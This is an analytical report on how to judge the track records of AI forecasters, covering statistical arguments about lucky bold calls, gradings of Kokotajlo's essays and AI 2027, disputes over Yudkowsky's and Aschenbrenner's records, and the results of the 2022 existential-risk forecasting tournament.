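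Forecasters who were more successful at calling extremes were less accurate overall. That success had a correlation of 0.53 with the size of a forecaster's average error. In the *Harvard Business Review* interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst with the most correct calls of extremes, six, was off by 41.5% on average, while the others were off by 17.4%.

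One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, had visited a California clothing company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn concluded that people had money to spend, forecast high inflation when most others expected it to be low, and came first. In the previous two rankings, Sohn had been 43rd and 49th out of 55.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* gives Denrell and Fang's explanation. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who consider all available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a single clue predict them often, so when one happens, they are more likely to have predicted it.

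This is consistent with the calculation in which a bold hit raised the chance of skill from 5% to 24%, because that calculation assumed that everyone makes the same number of bold calls. Suppose instead that a skilled forecaster makes one bold call while everyone else makes 20. The skilled forecaster has a 30% chance of a hit, and each of the others has a 64% chance of at least one. Learning only that someone has had a hit then lowers the chance that they are skilled from 5% to 2.4%, even though a skilled person's bold call is six times as likely to come true as anyone else's. To judge what a hit shows about skill, a listener needs to know how many bold calls the person has made.

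Judging forecasters only on extreme events can make a worse forecaster look better, even with plenty of data. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared two forecasters. One made the best possible forecast each time. The other, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all the outcomes, the best forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the best forecaster missed by 1.35 on average and the extremist by 1.16.

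Lerch and colleagues propose selecting cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened. Asking who foresaw the rise of chatbots selects by what happened, like looking only at the highest 5% of outcomes. It is fairer to collect everyone who predicted something equally dramatic about technology and see how often those predictions came true.

A reviewer on the markets blog Daily Speculations complained that Denrell and Fang used only three years of data, which is very little, and that their measure has the result built into it, since people whose forecasts are often far from the average will naturally have larger errors. The first complaint is fair. The second explains the finding more than it refutes it, because listeners should want to know whether a forecaster often makes wild forecasts. But it does limit the finding, because nothing in these data shows that a correct call is a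 further reason to distrust someone once a listener knows how often they make extreme forecasts.

In an interview, Denrell made stronger claims than the data support, saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all and that even two of them are probably a fluke. The claim about two successful predictions holds if only 1% of forecasters are skilled. It doesn't hold if 5% are skilled and the listener knows that the predictions were independent and were the only ones the forecaster made.

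Lists of misses can mislead too. Keohane's main example is Nouriel Roubini, an economist who warned of the coming recession in 2006 and became famous when it arrived. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009, but it ended the year near $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. These errors are real, but Keohane chose them for an article about how often prophets are wrong. They show that Roubini was fallible, but we would need a complete list of his predictions to tell whether he was worse than other economists.

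### Forecasters who use a model

Denrell and Fang's warning is about people who overreact to clues, so it should apply less to someone who derives a bold forecast from a published model. A model fixes in advance how far new evidence moves the forecast. Other people can also run it on past years or other questions and find misses that its author never mentioned. The survey doesn't show how much this matters, because it ranks economists by the numbers they gave, regardless of whether those came from a model or a hunch.

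Denrell made an exception for Nate Silver, a statistician whose model got all fifty states right in the 2012 US presidential election. Denrell's reason was that Silver had been saying much the same thing as others, only more precisely. That reason doesn't apply to an AI forecaster whose model gives a date decades before everyone else's.

Forecasters who use a model can also overreact. Sohn's mistake in method was to draw a conclusion about the whole economy from one company's order book. Someone who extrapolates two years of rapid progress on a benchmark over a decade may be making much the same mistake, even with better calculations. The equations make the overreaction easier for others to find, but they don't prevent it.

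The best evidence about a model's reliability is its record over many forecasts, including dull ones. A correct forecast is little better than a lucky guess if the author published the model only after it gave a startling answer, or replaced it whenever it failed. Several correct forecasts from one model may also amount to a single test, because they all rest on the same few assumptions.

This exception doesn't help Kokotajlo's essay much, because the essay is largely intuitive. But he wrote it five years ahead, so he couldn't have relied on hindsight.

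### Predicting in advance and explaining afterwards

Many philosophers think that a theory earns more support from facts it predicted than from facts its author already knew. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) illustrates this with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, reports the results, and predicts heads on the next. Another writes down 100 results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both people have now stated the same 100 results, supported by the same 99 tosses. But almost everyone gives the first person's final prediction a 50% chance of being right, and the second person's a chance near 100%.

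Maher used Bayes' rule to explain the difference between predicting results and reading them back, with the simplifying assumption that a person's method is either perfectly reliable or no better than chance. Anybody can read back results they have seen, so doing it is no evidence of a reliable method. Predicting them correctly is evidence, because a guesser would have only a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance of succeeding. If *r* is the chance that the method is reliable, given the evidence so far, the chance that the next call is right is *r* + (1 − *r*)/2.

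Even a shorter run has a large effect. Suppose that one person in 1,000 can foresee coin tosses. Ten correct predictions multiply the odds that someone has this ability by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, raising the probability to about 51%. The chance that their next call is right is then about 75%. If they had only reported ten results after seeing them, that chance would still be about 50%.

In 1871, Mendeleyev arranged the known elements in a table and claimed that three gaps in it belonged to undiscovered elements, which he described. Chemists were skeptical until a French chemist discovered gallium, which matched one of the descriptions. Their confidence in the remaining predictions rose sharply, and rose again with the discovery of scandium. The Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal before anyone had found the third element. Maher points out that the table had already fitted 62 elements, so two more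 could hardly have made such a difference unless chemists cared that Mendeleyev had predicted them.

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he argued that people who propose a theory before the data come in usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason deserves the credit. On this view, a reader who can examine a forecaster's reasons gains nothing from knowing when the forecaster stated them.

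The philosopher Roger White replied to this kind of objection in 2003 by comparing a theorist to an archer. If a theory fits the facts, its author either designed it to fit them or was aiming reliably at the truth. When the author couldn't have designed it to fit, the success is evidence of good aim. White argued that this evidence has some value even to a fully informed observer, because nobody can tell exactly how reliable a person's judgment is by inspecting their reasons. That seems right for AI timelines, where much of the argument is about how much weight to give considerations everyone knows about.

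The advantage of prediction shrinks when the pattern is obvious. The philosopher Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the tosses strictly alternated between heads and tails. It then makes little difference whether a person predicted the first 99 tosses or only saw them, because anyone can see how the sequence continues. Similarly, there is little reason to trust an AI forecaster more for predicting that a well-known trend in computing power would continue. The advantage is greatest when many different explanations could be fitted to the results afterward. Someone who tries dozens of curves on past AI progress will find one that fits, but the fit is almost no evidence of what will happen next year.

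Maher's proof also requires, among other conditions, that reliable forecasters be at least as likely as guessers to make a prediction about the event. This condition connects the proof to Denrell and Fang's result. If reckless people make most of the bold calls while careful ones stay silent, making such a call is itself evidence of unreliability, and being right may not outweigh it. Maher thought the condition normally holds in science, but it is much less safe to assume it of people who compete for attention online.

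One surprising success can count for a lot if skilled forecasters are much more likely than others to achieve it. If a call would come true 10% of the time for skilled forecasters but only 0.1% of the time for others, a correct call has a likelihood ratio of 100, which would raise a 5% probability that the forecaster is skilled to 84%. Guessing a winning lottery number is far more surprising, but its likelihood ratio is 1 because forecasting skill doesn't make it more likely.

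The best way to judge how surprising a call about AI was is to compare it with what other informed people were saying at the time. This also limits how much a correct call can show about the forecaster's skill. If informed people without special skill had a 40% chance of getting the call right, a correct call has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, even if skilled forecasters are never wrong, and raises the chance of skill from 5% to 12%. If they had a 5% chance of getting it right, one correct call can raise the chance of skill from 5% to at most 51%.

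## What do the records of well-known AI forecasters show?

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best-known track record in AI forecasting, and most of it comes from one essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The essay is a story of how AI would develop in each year from 2022 to 2026.

Kokotajlo explained his method to Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk. He made his best guess about the next year, treated it as if it had happened, and then did the same for the year after. He knew this would produce errors, since a detailed story is much less likely to be entirely true than a few narrow claims. But writing everything down helped him see whether the steps were consistent and raised questions he wouldn't have thought to ask. He says events have followed the story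 more closely than he expected.

These are some of the clearest hits and misses, apart from the misdated chip restrictions and Diplomacy win that Alexander had already pointed out:

| Year in the essay | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn back their training costs within a year or so | Right: OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
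| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Close: xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as many new factories open | Wrong: it got worse, and most new factories were late |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps, each with its own technology | Wrong, at least on that scale |
| 2025 | Attention shifts from making models bigger to letting them work longer before they answer | Right |
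| 2025 | Companies create AI agents by training language models on games | Half right: the agents came, but from training on coding, mathematics and web research |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally take off | Right |
| 2026 | The assistants play video games with their users | Wrong: it costs too much and would earn little |

Kokotajlo's predictions were most accurate about how the technology would develop, and less accurate about factories, politics and products. He also underestimated how popular AI would become. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, but by his own count the number is already in the billions.

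The propaganda forecast is still hard to settle. Kokotajlo told Collier that it was probably wrong, but that the effect could be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. A forecast that might have come true unnoticed adds little to a track record, whether graders mark it right or wrong.

### The 2025 grading

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the most systematic review of the essay. It grades 35 statements from the sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024 that could count as predictions.

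| Year | Predictions graded | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The bottom row here is the sum of the yearly rows. The post's own total row has 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which doesn't add up to 35.)

54% of the predictions were fully correct. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

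The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Lifland didn't review every prediction carefully and doesn't endorse all the scores.

The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (generally known in 2021) to 5 (prescient, with no trend pointing to it). Every prediction marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's errors were all in the more speculative claims. This is a good sign, because someone who was guessing would have got some of the easy ones wrong too.

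Kokotajlo's 19 out of 35 is hard to judge. The post compares him only with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whom the consultancy Arb had graded on the same scales. On a scale from 0 to 2 for correctness, Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 (or 1.34, going by the yearly rows) and Asimov 0.82. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo three years at most, so the grader rightly calls the comparison unfair. It would be much better to compare Kokotajlo with other people who followed AI closely in August 2021, but nobody seems to have collected their predictions. A Brier score can't be calculated either, because the essay attached no probabilities to its claims. And many of the 19 hits follow from the same few assumptions about scaling up language models, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 independent hits would be.

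Even the grades for individual predictions are uncertain. One prediction in the essay was that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than the previous year's. It was among the three predictions that most impressed the 2025 grader, but Collier counted it among those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models that year. Both readings are reasonable, depending on what counts as "substantially" bigger.

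### Good judgment, or watching the right field?

When Collier asked how he had done it, Kokotajlo said he was "just reasoning through the implications of the technology that was already available". Once a model can predict text well, the obvious next step is to train it to write text, which gives you a chatbot. After that, you let it write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and then you have several copies divide up the work and check each other. He predicted the size of future models by extrapolating trends that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had studied. He thinks he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

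On this account, the essay was less daring than it looks today. Kokotajlo also recalls people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI telling him at the time that it seemed about right. If many insiders would have made the same predictions, his correct ones mostly show that he was an insider. As calculated in the previous section, a correct prediction that informed people would get right 40% of the time multiplies the odds that a forecaster has special skill by at most 2.5.

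Choosing the right field to watch is arguably a large part of good judgment. Few people took language models as seriously as Kokotajlo did in 2021, and fewer still were willing to publish dated predictions of where they would lead. Why he was worth listening to didn't matter to a reader then, but it does now that a huge number of people follow AI closely. He should still have his advantage if it came from reasoning better than others about the same facts, but most of it has gone if it came from paying attention early. We can't tell which from his essay alone, since nobody asked other insiders to write one like it.

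Collier, who found the 2021 essay's accuracy alarming, asked Kokotajlo how much it should increase trust in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the 2021 essay did, but it predicts more technological change. The 2021 essay covered the steps from models that predict text, to models that write it, to models that reason at length, to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organizations of AIs, models that keep learning as they work, entirely new designs, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Kokotajlo's record therefore supports the first half of *AI 2027* much more than the second, because the first half continues trends he has already predicted well.

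### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers than the 2021 essay, which makes it easier to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario by estimating how fast the world was moving compared with it. If the scenario predicted that something would take six months and it took twelve, it moved at 50% of the predicted pace.

In February 2026 they estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace overall. In July, with more data, they said it looked more like 75%. The qualitative predictions were mostly on schedule. One was that coding agents would begin to transform programming in 2025, while agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users.

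The weakest area was SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI fixes real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's speedup of AI research was also behind the prediction, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of where it started.

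Revenue was the strongest area, with OpenAI earning at a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Total computing power grew mostly at the predicted pace, though the computing power used in the largest single training run may not have.

A survey of other forecasters about 2025 gives some idea of how hard these predictions were. Its respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench, expecting a year-end score of 88% when the actual figure was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. *AI 2027* shared the first error but avoided the second, which is modest evidence of skill.

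The grade for coding time horizons, meaning the length of software task that AI can complete, depends on which prediction is graded. Progress was at 104% of the pace the forecasters' model implied, but only 66% of the pace shown on the graph they published in April 2025, which contained an error. The higher figure is a better test of their understanding, but a public track record should use the published line, since otherwise forecasters could correct their predictions after seeing the results.

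Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, which is a reason for caution, but they don't seem to have been generous. Their February score would have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions, but they chose to average over categories, which gave a lower figure.

### Dates that moved out and back

While events were progressing more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario, its authors were changing their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024 and 2028 by the time the scenario was published. Over the following year, he moved it later again, then back earlier.

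| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Not given separately |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

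The last row is for a more demanding milestone than the rows above it, so the final change is larger than it looks.

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April change. METR had released an improved version of its time horizon measurements, and newly tested models were continuing the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That second adjustment was a judgment about a single model, which is hard to check.

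By August the group had two more ways to forecast the Automated Coder. One extrapolated company revenue, and the other how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that all the methods gave similar dates. They also regraded progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. But they still disagreed a good deal about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead's 90% date was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070.

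Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). On this measure the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though a closely related measure had been one of the scenario's weak points in February.

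Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at under 4%. The group openly acknowledged the miss and began looking for the fault. They based a new forecast on simple extrapolations and on a filtered version of the model that kept only the simulated futures matching METR's figures.

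The November forecast depends most on METR's estimate, so the quality of that estimate is a better reason to believe or doubt the forecast than the group's track record. If the estimate is right, the group's model has just failed an important test. The 2021 essay's success came from Kokotajlo's intuition, which isn't the main basis for the new forecast either. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speedup of only about 1.2 times, which would hardly justify so large a change.

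### Which version earns the credit?

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, many people will say that *AI 2027* was right. If it arrives in 2029, someone could point to Kokotajlo's median from the start of 2026, and if it arrives in 2032, to Lifland's. Between them, the authors have named dates close to almost any year in that range. Revising forecasts is good practice, as the tournaments suggested, but a fair grader has to choose which version to grade before knowing the outcome, and compare it with others' forecasts from the same day. A forecast of 2027 deserves far more credit if someone made it in April 2025 than if they made it in November 2026, when they could read METR's report.

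The April 2025 version is also easy to misread, because 2027 was its authors' modal (single most likely) year, not their median, and a modal year can still be unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the intelligence explosion comes before 2027, 20% that it comes in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029, and 40% spread thinly over later years or never. The mode is 2027, because no other year gets as much as 20%. The median is early 2029, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. This forecaster could honestly write a scenario set in 2027 while thinking it 70% likely that the explosion will come later or never.

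Alexander suggested treating *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he expected reality to be slower about four times out of five. A pace below 100% is then what the authors should have predicted. A rough calculation shows how far below. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. If Kokotajlo's median of 2028 meant the middle of that year, he expected it to take about 39 months, and 27 / 39 is 69%. That is almost exactly the pace that he and Lifland later measured, at 65% and then 75%. For a co-author with a median of mid-2031 the expected pace would have been only 36%, so the same results came as a surprise in the fast direction. (This assumes that progress in the first year is a fair guide to the rest, which nobody knows.)

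In early 2026 the Guardian, the Washington Post and others reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its predictions. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that these articles had compared its old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. It admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had also named the scenario after its modal year, so readers could easily take that year as the forecast.

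### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Kokotajlo has published dated forecasts that other people can grade, while Eliezer Yudkowsky has mostly declined to, and people disagree much more about Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop and spread the idea that advanced AI could kill everyone. In spring 2022, as Metaculus forecasters were bringing forward their dates for AGI, he mocked people who update slowly in "excruciatingly predictable directions" toward conclusions he had jumped to years before.

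The pseudonymous writer Jotto999 (2022) responded with *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The post compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who constantly warns that something bad is coming, refuses to say when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. It argues that forecasters deserve prestige only if their forecasts meet four conditions:

- They are on record in advance.
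- They are so unambiguous that people agree on whether the event happened.
- They include probabilities, so that others can check calibration.
- There are enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

Tournament records meet all four conditions. *What 2026 Looks Like* clearly meets only the first. *AI 2027* does better on the second because it has more numbers, but it doesn't give a probability for each prediction, and its predictions are closely linked. A record that fails some of the conditions can still be evidence, as Kokotajlo's is, but nobody can score it properly, and a friendly or hostile grader can influence the result much more.

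Yudkowsky replied that he had implicitly predicted in an April 2022 tweet that Metaculus would shorten its timeline again within three years, and it had done so within a month. He called this a successful advance prediction. One skeptic in the discussion pointed out that if the change had never come, everyone would have forgotten the tweet, or Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another argued that a five-year change in such a volatile forecast was very likely anyway. The Metaculus median later moved from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and then back to 2038, which supports this argument.

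Kokotajlo partly defended Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky had a point about Metaculus and had never claimed to have a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo added that he didn't have much of a track record himself. He believed his AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust the site over either him or Yudkowsky. This was nine months after *What 2026 Looks Like*, when almost none of its predictions had come due.

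Yudkowsky has also said that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about whether a small group could build an AI that rapidly outgrows the rest of the world. In the replies to Jotto999, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been more right about how soon AI would matter and about the importance of general methods over specialized engineering. But he thought Yudkowsky looked worse on the central question, because AI had become a business of giant projects costing billions. Another reader noted that Hanson had expected AI to make use of CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing. That prediction failed with the arrival of language models. Either man could reasonably claim to have won, depending on which parts of the debate one counts.

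Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one proper test. Christiano gave an 8% probability, and Yudkowsky 16%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky, but only by a likelihood ratio of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Both men had thought it unlikely, and Christiano had warned beforehand that the result would be mostly noise.

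The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, made the case against Yudkowsky with a list of failures. These are the main ones:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010 at the latest.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
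- In 2008 he imagined a few programmers in a basement achieving a sudden breakthrough with little computing power, whereas progress since then has needed enormous amounts of it.
- In the 2010s he treated several arguments for AI risk as much closer to decisive than Garfinkel thinks they were.

Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and that people shouldn't defer to him more than to others who have thought hard about AI risk. Garfinkel regarded only the first two examples as clear failures. The last one is a miss only if the reader accepts Garfinkel's view of those arguments.

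Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He still thought the list was fair, because Yudkowsky so often draws attention to his own successes. A reader of the link-post on another forum asked why anyone would publish a sample they knew to be misleading. Garfinkel later explained that he had picked the examples that came to mind first, and conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about deference. But he stood by the charge of overconfidence. He also rejected the excuse that the nanotechnology prediction was a youthful mistake, no worse than a bad school essay, since Yudkowsky had helped found an organization and spent years of his career acting on it.

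Neither Garfinkel's list nor Yudkowsky's boasts meet Jotto999's conditions for a track record. Garfinkel chose the items after the fact, and most of them had no probabilities. Yudkowsky's admirers could make an equally selective list of successes that includes his purchase of shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, and omits the two bets a public registry shows him losing. Still, the 2001 prediction matters more here than the other items because it was an AI timeline, gave dates, and was wrong. It should lower trust in his dates only somewhat, since it is a single old error and Yudkowsky has since disavowed his work from before 2003.

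Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have failures, and that people with clean records have often never made a big claim. He would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence and then take Yudkowsky's general view of AI very seriously. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable probabilities. I think Garfinkel is right about timelines in particular, because a timeline consists of probabilities and dates. Ngo's correction is sensible in principle, but we can't work out how large it should be from a handful of misses chosen by a critic.

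### One essay, several verdicts

How accurate Leopold Aschenbrenner looks depends a lot on who grades him, even though his predictions were fairly specific. In June 2024, having recently left OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Several people have since graded it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight major predictions and marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) uses evidence up to May 2026 and gives a more divided verdict.

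| Claim | *Two year scorecard* | *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and investment grow very fast | On track, with investment ahead of forecast | Mostly right so far |
| Open models fade, and secrecy can protect America's lead | Wrong | Right that the technology would spread to China, wrong about how |
| The US government takes charge of building AGI by 2027–28 | Open | Mostly unfulfilled, with related policies moving the other way |
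| Researchers can probably make advanced AI safe with methods like today's | Not graded | Probably the claim that has aged worst |

The graders mostly agree about the facts. Both say that Chinese companies came close to the American frontier without needing to steal the leading models. The scorecard marks Aschenbrenner's prediction about secrecy wrong because a careful reader in 2024 would have taken it to mean that open models would fall behind. Its author admits that the prediction was right on a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay secret. A commenter argued that open models were still so far behind that the prediction wasn't a clear miss.

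The two also treat deadlines differently. The scorecard leaves open Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government will start a national AGI project by 2028, because the deadline hasn't passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* instead judges his predictions by the direction of events so far, and calls its verdict provisional. It notes that the United States loosened its chip export controls when Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten them, and that Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars he had in mind.

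Which claims a grader includes can matter even more. The scorecard's tally of three on track and one wrong leaves out two predictions that its author discusses separately. One was that AI revenue would reach a rate of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Revenue was well behind that in March, when the highest estimate was about $60 billion. The other was that people would experience new models as a shocking leap. Counting both as misses would have made the tally three on track and three wrong. The author was open about leaving them out and, as few graders do, stated in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on the prediction about open models goes back to "open" if those models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

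We can't yet judge from these grades whether Aschenbrenner's timeline is right. His correct predictions are mostly about the inputs to AI, such as chips, electricity and money. They support the claim that companies would try to build AGI on the scale he described, but AGI by 2027 also requires those inputs to be enough. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* adds that anyone who read specialist chip analysts and company presentations could have worked out most of his infrastructure predictions. The same doubt applies to Kokotajlo's essay.

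Aschenbrenner says he tells "the modal story" to be concrete, and *AI 2027* does the same. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that this works for processes that follow steady trends, such as computing power, but works badly for elections and alliances. Kokotajlo's record fits this pattern fairly well, since he foresaw reasoning models but not the politics of the internet. However, both men's timelines also depend on politics. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and neither man's record gives much reason to trust his predictions about whether governments will do so.

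## How well have superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders predicted AI progress?

Individual records like Kokotajlo's are hard to judge because nobody else answered the same questions at the same time. Two large projects have since asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about AI. Both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters were usually further off. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, tended to predict dates that were too early.

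### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the expert panel whose AGI dates opened this report. It also held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

Accounts of the tournament differ on the size of the two groups. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counted 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The later figures are almost certainly right, because the original report lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate.

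The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged these into mixed groups, which debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable once the answers were known. Answers about 2100 would come too late for this, so for the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will predict. They also paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The format may have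 been partly to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who as a group worry a lot about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The expert forecasts therefore come from people who were unusually interested in these risks and willing to keep debating them, and who may not think like other AI researchers.

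By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
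| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four tests, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four. If their average correlation was 0.5 (an assumed figure), they carry about as much information as 1.6 independent tests and favor the experts by roughly 5 to 1. Treating the tests as independent and multiplying their likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1. Even the lower ratio is decent evidence that these experts understood AI better than these superforecasters did.

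Doing better than the superforecasters doesn't make the experts good at predicting AI. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts' figures may also come from only a few AI specialists. Hadshar reports that only between five and nine of them answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

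An earlier contest had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who came from the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated. Superforecasters therefore did poorly in both this contest and the 2022 one, although both covered the same burst of progress in language models.

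### Why the two groups tied overall

Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but not on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

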